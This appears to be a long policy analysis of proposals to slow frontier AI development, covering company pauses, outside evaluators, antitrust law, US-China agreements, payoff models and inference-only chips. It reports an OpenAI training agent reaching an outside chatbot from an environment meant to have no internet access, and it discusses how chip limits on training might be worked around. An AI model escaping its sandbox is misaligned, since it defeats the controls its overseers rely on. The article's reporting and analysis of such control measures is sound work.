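METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its researchers knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. Permanent evaluators would have more time and see more, but they would still depend on the company's goodwill unless a law gave them a right to be there.

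Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* questions how independent METR can be of Anthropic. Part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The magazine also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. These connections don't show that anyone has softened a finding. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI, a worrying result for a company that warns about recursive self-improvement. Still, a rival asked to slow down because of METR's findings could reasonably want an evaluator with fewer ties to Anthropic.

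In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei says that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he also prefers regulation to a purely voluntary agreement because regulation would bind companies that refuse to join. A third step would extend coordination to authoritarian governments through four levels of agreement, the last of which is a full pause.

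Within 48 hours, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business had endorsed the essay, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman agreed that companies need to pace the frontier and promised to admit independent evaluators, which is the plan's first step. Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The plan's second step depends on companies accepting particular limits on themselves, which is a much greater commitment than agreeing that the industry should slow down.

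Musk's own idea is that rival companies, including Chinese ones, should test each other's models. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them. The testing would also give rivals a close look at a company's newest work. Unless companies shared unreleased models as well as finished ones, the tests would miss accidents during training and internal testing.

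### What the companies have done

OpenAI has paused twice. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. In August the company disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The company also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the inference being monitored.

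OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

The second pause came in September, after an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI then had other agents search its defences for weaknesses. They found flaws in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training restarted on 1 October without internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will restore access once better safeguards justify it, but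 hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, defended the two-week pause in August by arguing that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether companies do so by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) added that nothing guarantees companies will take enough time. By Toner's standard, who decides that the work is finished matters more than how long a pause lasts, and OpenAI made that decision in both cases.

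Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has gone further than his company, writing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards.

Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic has also held back the general release of some new models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic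 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Outsiders can't check much of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. Its author still believes the company postponed something, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. He also notes that Anthropic released its commercial models as usual, one ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more ten days before the listing.

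### What a waiting period would slow

Under its other new measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. This is the closest thing so far to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the new model makes research *r* times as fast as the old one did, and the company must wait *w* days before using it. Researchers keep using the old model in the meantime, so they lose only the extra speed. If finishing the next generation with the old model alone would take longer than *w* days, the wait delays that generation by *w* × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

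| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old one | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

While each model helps only a little more than the last, even the legal version would delay a company by one to three weeks per generation. The rule matters mainly if progress becomes explosive. Without it, a model might build its successor in a day, and the successor might do the same the next day. A 14-day wait would limit this to about 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit it to four to six. Twenty-six generations a year would still be extremely fast. People would have some time to notice a runaway process, but perhaps not enough to understand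 each model before the next one arrived.

The rule's scope is also unclear. It exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and the company decides which work qualifies. A method that makes a model better at following instructions, for example, serves safety but also makes the model more useful for research. An embedded evaluator could judge such cases, but would need to know what hundreds of researchers were doing each day.

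Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its 14-day wait. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is a rough measure of how much longer the company will wait when its rivals have to wait too.

### Why competitors struggle to keep the bargain

A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios reported that it withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Four months later, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company would only change which company led, and that letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

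According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. A company with a lead can absorb one such delay, but it can't repeat it with each new model unless its rivals slow down as well.

An agreement among AI companies to slow down together may be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the country's main antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. A standard example is a deal between competitors to produce less. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause has that form, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

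The legal risk depends on the plan's design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, since there is no agreement. The risk is high if the companies sign a contract with one another. Having each company sign separately with the same auditor would be easier to defend than a contract between them, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.

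Firm commitments, notices to competitors, checks and penalties for cheating would make a pause reliable, but they would also give a prosecutor evidence that an agreement exists.

Companies might reply that they were acting for safety. A professional society of engineers tried this defense in the 1970s, arguing that without its ban on competitive bidding, price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is a catastrophe for people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the harm, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

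Politicians have sent mixed signals. In September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). But encouragement from legislators is no defence in an antitrust case. Congress could provide one with an exemption like the one that already covers companies that share information about cyberattacks, as an earlier article in the legal publication Lawfare proposed. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue new guidelines on which safety agreements they would judge on their merits.

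Felstead prefers a law that would require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds. Most of the antitrust problem would disappear because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. A law would also bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. Felstead considers a law the least likely solution in the near term.

Even if antitrust law changed, the companies would still face pressure from investors. While Anthropic was asking the whole industry to slow down, it was preparing to tell investors before its listing about more than $30 trillion of potential revenue. Its prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its sales. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, had raised $20 billion to build infrastructure faster.

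Investors have been relaxed so far. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the six-week delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is hard to interpret. A six-week delay also costs little compared with a year-long one. A long slowdown would test investors' patience much more, especially if a competitor released a better model during it.

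### Who gains from a slower race

Many critics suspect that the companies want rules that would protect them. Economists call this regulatory capture. George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries usually obtain their regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

The mildest version of the charge is that the danger is real but the wrong people would be in control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse and that regulation can change what companies find profitable. He objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down.

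The American Conservative goes further and predicts a cartel. Large companies can pay for audits, evaluators and lawyers that start-ups often can't afford. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that nobody can sell cheap generic copies. Its main concern is open models. Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and the newspaper considers this a restriction on open-source competitors.

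Supporters answer that the rules can leave small companies alone. Frontier AI laws have applied their requirements only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to a Lawfare article on Amodei's proposals. Start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them the costs, and the article recommends looking at what happens to them in practice instead of relying on a bill's text. Anthropic has said that it never advocated a ban on open models, though it wants a crackdown on companies that train models on the outputs of other companies' models, Willison reported.

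The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and paperwork cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so they favour large companies. A required wait before a new frontier model can be used to build the next one instead restrains the leading companies. A start-up two years behind has no frontier model to hold back and gains time to catch up. The leaders would still benefit from slowing down together, since none of them would have to spend so heavily to avoid being overtaken by the others. Much would depend on who defined a frontier model. If the existing leaders wrote the definition, they could make it cover a promising newcomer.

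OpenAI, too, now supports mandatory national safety requirements, and it is backing four bills in California until Congress acts, according to a policy statement. A leading company might ask for regulation because it expects to gain from it, as a critic could argue, or because it sincerely wants to slow down but fears losing ground if it does so alone. Since both motives would lead to the same request, the details of the bills the companies support and oppose are better evidence of which one is at work.

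Other critics think the companies are asking for far too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticises Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which a leading company sets an example on safety and its rivals copy it. Amodei admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then drawing others into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards a safety standard he considers woefully inadequate. He doubts this is a good trade.

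The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

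The companies can hardly tell the court that their chief executives exaggerated, but if they stand by the warnings they support the plaintiffs' case. Their best defence may be that the danger is real but manageable, which is roughly what Amodei argues in his essays. The court would then have to examine how well they are managing it, probably starting with the July attack.

If the non-profits won, the defendants would no longer need to trust one another, since the same court would be watching all of them, and obeying its order would be much easier to defend under antitrust law than a private agreement. But the order would bind only the companies in the case, so a developer in China, or an American one that the plaintiffs had not sued, could carry on. The suit may also do harm if it fails, because lawyers at every frontier developer now have a reason to tell executives and researchers to say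 less about the risks they see.

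## Whether the United States and China would agree

Even a binding American law would not stop Chinese developers, so the third step of Amodei's plan is coordination with authoritarian governments. In January 2026 he thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible because autocracies would continue if democracies slowed down, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026). By September he was proposing four levels of agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes them as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, testing of powerful models before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause.

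### What the two governments have said

President Trump rejected a slowdown on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins". Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times was just as hostile, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" that used safety as cover for holding back Chinese AI. According to TechRadar, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". He objected more to Amodei's treatment of China as an enemy than to limits on AI.

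The two governments were nevertheless preparing to talk. President Xi visited Washington later that month, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. The White House also took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The visit also led to an extended tariff truce and a Chinese promise to buy American coal, but some analysts thought the AI channel might matter most (The News International, 2026, *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?*).

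Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi also spoke of working together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the military agreement. At the APEC summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to be careful".

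In the same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay doesn't commit the government to anything, but it may make it easier for Chinese officials to raise the subject.

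### Bans on particular uses

The United States and China would each give up little by agreeing to ban AI help with biological weapons, because neither wants a terrorist group to have such help. Each government can also do much of the checking without the other's permission, by downloading or renting the other country's models and asking them dangerous questions. Neither can test a model that the other's military keeps to itself.

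Complying would be somewhat harder for Chinese developers, though, because they publish the weights of many of their best models. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. An American company that keeps its weights private can add a filter later, but a Chinese developer might have to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model or stop publishing the weights.

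The existing agreements between the two countries are narrow bans of this sort. In November 2024 they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, a precedent that The Korea Times has urged them to build on. Neither government gave up much, since each has its own reasons to keep humans in control of such decisions. They also can't check each other's compliance, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved a computer's recommendation.

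The Shenzhen understanding covers all major military operations and could require both countries to give up more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, and a human who carefully considers each decision slows that down. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That is probably why the leaders could reach it.

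### Testing before release

At Amodei's second level, both countries would test powerful models before release for alignment and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Each would give up some speed and possibly some secrets. A detailed report that a model can break into a certain kind of network would help the other side's intelligence service, so the governments would probably tell each other only that a test took place and whether the model passed. Each would then have to trust the other's testers or let foreign testers in.

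The United States has shown that it can control releases at home. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had asked only for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. A Lawfare analysis in October called the combination a licensing system in practice.

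The June order is evidence of what a government can do when a company on its own territory might refuse. The US government didn't need a new law or a treaty, and customers could see that the models were gone. An order to stop training would be much harder to check, because a company can train a model that no customer uses. A rule about releases also would not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face.

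The power to compel a company does not make a government's promise reliable either. The Commerce Department's restrictions ended after 19 days, and Beijing would have to consider that a future restriction might end as quickly. The order also did not bind Chinese developers, so an agreement would need the Chinese government to use its own powers over them.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's precedent for the third level is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles. Aditya Sinha, a policy writer, objects in The New Indian Express that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. A data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs such as compute.

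Auditors inside AI companies could see much more than a satellite could. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China need no futuristic technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. Auditors could check how much compute goes to research, or when researchers first used a new model to help build the next one.

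This answers Sinha's objection for companies that auditors know about and may enter, but not for secret government laboratories. METR's visit to OpenAI suggests that auditors would struggle with the volume of records even at a cooperative company. A Chinese auditor at Anthropic or an American auditor at DeepSeek would also learn things that help developers in their own country. Auditors from other countries might be more acceptable, but outsiders would still learn the company's secrets.

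Even with perfect measurement, the two governments would have to decide whether the limit should preserve the American lead. If American developers are a year ahead and both countries improve at the same limited speed, the Americans will still be a year ahead when the agreement ends. If both may improve only up to a fixed ceiling, the Chinese developers will catch up. Washington would therefore prefer a common speed and Beijing a common ceiling. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Trump wants the United States to stay in first place, so this disagreement may be harder to settle than the technical one.

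### A full pause

A pause is easier to check than a speed limit in one way: inspectors wouldn't have to judge how fast a company was improving, because any large training run would break the agreement. They would still have to find hidden sites and distinguish training from permitted inference.

During a pause, the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead and the income from better models, while China would give up the chance to catch up. But if the pause covered only training, China could spend the time building chip factories and come out stronger. An American negotiator would therefore want limits on new hardware as well, and a Chinese negotiator would want an end to export controls.

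Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that if China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

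Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, and the United States might be able to give up that much of its lead without a deal with China. Lifland expects the work to require many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on his view an agreement with China is probably necessary.

In a long pause, both countries would also have to resist cheating for years. The group's Plan A has the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models mathematically how long such restraint could last. In the model, both countries gain from a lower risk of catastrophe and lower development costs, and they can spend some of those gains on checking each other, but each still has a reason to advance in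 secret. Cooperation can last until about month 32 if monitoring costs half as much as assumed, but it can't begin if monitoring costs twice as much. Cheap monitoring alone would therefore support little more than half of a five-year pause, though faster responses to cheating and verified safety commitments would make cooperation last longer.

### When pausing is the better choice

A table of payoffs shows what each government would have to believe before it paused. The numbers are illustrative, and higher numbers mean better outcomes.

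| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 4 for each | US 0, China 3 |
| United States races | US 3, China 0 | 1 for each |

Racing alone is worth less than a joint pause here because the winner might lose control of what it builds, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. If the United States believes China will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Pausing is therefore at least as good as racing when *p* is one half or more. Two governments that both want a pause may still race because each doubts that the other will pause.

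Even verification that misses some cheating can greatly reduce the trust they need. Suppose that if one side races, the other has a probability *q* of detecting it in time to resume its own work, and that both then end up with a payoff of 1. Pausing is then the better choice if *p* is at least (1 − *q*)/(2 + *q*). The required confidence falls from 50% to 20% with a 50% chance of detection, and to about 3% with a 90% chance.

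A larger prize for winning has the opposite effect. If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, each government does better by racing whatever the other does, and the joint pause breaks down. Verification can restore it, because a cheater who is caught no longer gets the prize. A prize of 5 requires at least a 25% chance of detection, and a prize of 20 requires about 84%. If Trump is right that whoever wins AI wins everything, the chance of detection would have to be very high.

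How much a country would gain by winning an AI race is partly a matter of belief. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington promotes the idea of a race to superintelligence. The paper warns that if Washington provokes Beijing into racing, the United States could lose, the rivalry could lead to war, possibly nuclear, or humans could lose control to AI.

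Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) examine such choices in a fuller model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. They note that shortly after the institute called for a prohibition in October 2025, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This weakens the claim that the race is only American, though one company's ambition doesn't establish what the Chinese state wants.

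Their model has four parameters:

- the capability gap, which is how far the leading state is ahead
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, measured against the value of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, which makes the result of the race less predictable

Each state chooses either to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which carries no risk. Four outcomes are possible, depending on the parameters. Both states pause in "Safe Harmony", and both race in "Preemption". In "Trust", either a joint pause or a joint race could be stable, as in the table above with its original payoffs. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the trailing state races to overtake it.

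For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, the formulas give a stable joint pause if a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Up to a ratio of 8.9, however, racing remains the best reply to a rival that races. Above 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, or if uncertainty doubles, a joint pause becomes possible at a ratio of about 0.8.

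A government that took human extinction seriously would surely put its cost above 1.6, so whether a joint pause could hold depends heavily on the 15% risk estimate. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure by judgement, drawing on several surveys of researchers, whose estimates vary widely. If the risk were 5%, the cost would have to reach 2.9 before a joint pause could hold. Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express, and someone who puts the risk near zero has little reason to pause.

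"Pause" is also a loose term in the model, since a state that pauses only slows down to improve safety and can still win. The results therefore apply more to Amodei's speed limit than to a complete halt.

### Export controls and a slowdown together

Amodei wants the United States to slow down and also to widen its lead over China. He would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, act against smuggling and the rental of chips abroad, and stop Chinese companies from training cheaply on the outputs of American models. According to the Indian Express, he reasons that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

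Sinha thinks the two aims conflict. He reads the essay as a plan for Subversion because it assumes that the trailing state won't stop. He argues that in the Leuven model, Subversion ends when the trailing state becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and that taking away its chips doesn't make it more afraid. The model's formulas largely support him, but they also show that a larger lead has an advantage he leaves out. The table assumes a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty.

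| Leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice | Cost of catastrophe at which the trailing state would join a pause (safe win = 1) | Risk of catastrophe if only the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 12% |
| 73% | 2.8 | 9% |
| 88% | 3.6 | 6% |
| 98% | 4.1 | 1% |

As the lead grows, the trailing state has to fear a catastrophe more before it will agree to pause. It would probably lose the race anyway, so it has less to lose by racing, and cutting corners is its best chance of winning. Export controls widen the lead, which makes an agreement harder to reach. But they also make it safer for the leader to slow down alone, because a reckless rival is less likely to finish first. If both states raced, the risk of catastrophe would be 15%.

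Controls and a slowdown are thus compatible if the United States mainly wants to slow its own companies without being overtaken, but they conflict if it wants China to slow down too. The 1% in the last row is also too optimistic, because the model ends when one state wins, while in reality the loser could keep building its own superintelligence.

So far, export controls haven't prevented narrow agreements. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, and three days later the leaders reached their understanding on military decisions. That understanding didn't require China to give up any compute, but an agreement on the speed of AI development would. The Global Times's reaction suggests that the Chinese government would then see American controls as proof that safety was an excuse.

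Amodei's argument also has a timing problem. The swarm of AI agents he fears could be 6 to 12 months away, but he expects better conditions for negotiation to take years. His first two steps would have to manage the danger until then. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent says Chinese companies are ordering few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because they are building a domestic supply, although he believes they are many years behind. Once China has that supply, Washington can no longer offer access to chips in return for a deal.

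Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a deal that restrains both countries. Unlike controls that stay in place whatever China does, such a threat gives China a reason to sign, provided that the pressure ends once it signs.

Slowing American companies may also reduce the US lead by less than one might expect. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This argument depends on how much Chinese progress comes from American models. It is also weaker if Amodei's measures against copying succeed, since Chinese developers would already be working without that help.

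### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, thinks a durable system of control may come only after a crisis. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI and wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government, expect much the same. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they describe a scenario in which 93 million people lose electricity for a month and two million die. They think Trump would then deal directly with Xi, and they rule out a formal treaty because the Senate would have to ratify it.

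The Leuven model supports part of this argument. A disaster would make both governments see losing control as more harmful, and a joint pause becomes possible once they consider it harmful enough. But a disaster could also convince them that AI is a decisive weapon, which would make winning more important to them. If each blamed the other for the attack, they might race harder.

Smaller shocks have already had some effect. The November 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was reached without an AI disaster, and the September dialogue and hotline came two months after an incident that did little damage. Public opinion may also move the American government. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans, including a majority in every party, said AI was developing too fast. None of this has produced an agreement that slows AI development,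 so Chatham House may still be right about a durable system.

In a crisis, the two countries' leaders could agree to a pause quickly, but they would still have no way to tell whether the other side was keeping it. Jeremie Harris says the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped doesn't exist today, and he wants the United States to prepare enforcement tools in advance. AI Frontiers would reply that auditors could start now, but auditors need training, access rights and experience of what normal work at a frontier developer looks like. Anthropic has warned, in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that earlier verification systems took decades to build.

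An agreement between the United States and China might not last. The two presidents could make a deal without Senate approval, but the next US president could drop it the same way, and Beijing would know that when deciding how much to give up.

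## A ten-year pause built into chips

A later president would find it harder to abandon a pause if the machines needed to resume development no longer existed. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on such a pause. Two of them, William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch for about ten years to inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones.

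Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen describe the rest of the plan in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would phase out training-capable chips as the new ones became available, so that nobody could use the old ones to restart the race. Some of the old chips could stay in internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research that countries declared openly.

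Buterin's soft pause would stop every covered chip for a year or two, including those that serve customers. The hardwired pause would let AI services keep running, so governments might tolerate it for much longer.

### What training needs that inference doesn't

A language model consists mostly of layers that each multiply a list of incoming numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*. During inference, the chip computes *Wx* and passes the result on. *W* never changes, and the chip can soon discard *x*.

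Training starts with the same multiplication and then works backward through the layers. At each layer the chip receives a list *g*, which measures how much each of the layer's outputs affected the final error. It multiplies *g* by *W* with rows and columns swapped, which gives the corresponding list for the layer before. It also multiplies *g* by the stored *x* to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts *W* accordingly. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

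The chip therefore has to store every layer's *x* until the backward pass reaches it, along with running averages that guide the adjustments. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, not counting the stored inputs, while inference often uses one or two. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that training is also more sensitive to rounding errors and needs more precise numbers. Training chips need very fast links to one another as well.

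Generating text needs a lot of memory but, unlike training, little arithmetic. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a GPU's arithmetic units run at less than 10% of capacity during text generation. A chip designed for generating text could therefore leave out much of the hardware that training depends on and still do its job well.

### Making a chip that can't train

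Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict the operations training requires. Leaving out the special instructions for training wouldn't be enough. The Neural Engine, the part of Apple's processors that runs AI models, has no built-in operation for the backward pass. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) describes how to train on it anyway, by building the backward pass from ordinary forward operations and treating the weights as an input that can change. This works because the backward pass is mostly multiplication, which inference also requires.

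Some commercial inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, have the same weakness. Their owners could probably convert them to training with little effort, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper rates credible inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. Chips that can only perform operations in a rigid order may already be bad enough at training to qualify.

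A chip designer would have to restrict something that programmers can't easily work around. If the links between chips were slow, a small group of chips could still answer a user's question, but it would be hard to exchange results among 100,000 chips after every training step. Limits on memory or numerical precision would also hinder training. But developers would have ten years to learn to train within such limits, and a large reward for succeeding.

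The most restrictive design builds an approved model's weights into the circuits, so that nobody can change them. Such chips already exist. According to *AI baked into silicon*, the start-up Taalas can build in a different model in about two months by changing only two of a chip's roughly 100 metal layers. Buying such a chip is risky today because a better model soon comes out. A pause on training would remove much of that risk, as the Mint article argues. Even these chips need some changeable memory to keep track of the conversation, and *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) notes that fixing the weights does not help with that part of the work.

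A more flexible chip could check a digital signature on a model's weights before running it, much as Buterin's chips would check their weekly permission. It could then switch between approved models or accept a safety update. If someone found that a model built into a chip would help people make weapons, operators would have to filter its answers or scrap the hardware, because the weights couldn't be updated or replaced. With either design, somebody has to decide which models to approve. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede that the developers of those models could become privileged monopolists unless regulation prevented it.

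Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate. *Mutable Inference* (2026) presents a chip design that keeps adjusting a model's weights while the model is in use, partly by using memory bandwidth that would otherwise go unused. If customers came to expect models that learn during use, a ban on training-capable chips would deprive them of a useful product as well as preventing frontier training.

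### Who would have to agree

The authors think governments could enforce the ban because so few companies can make advanced AI chips.

| Stage | Main companies | Position | Government with the most direct power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, then Google and Amazon | Nvidia's chips supply more than half of the world's AI compute | United States |
| Manufacturing | TSMC | about 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and nearly all leading AI chips | Taiwan |
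| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly all of the supply | South Korea, United States |
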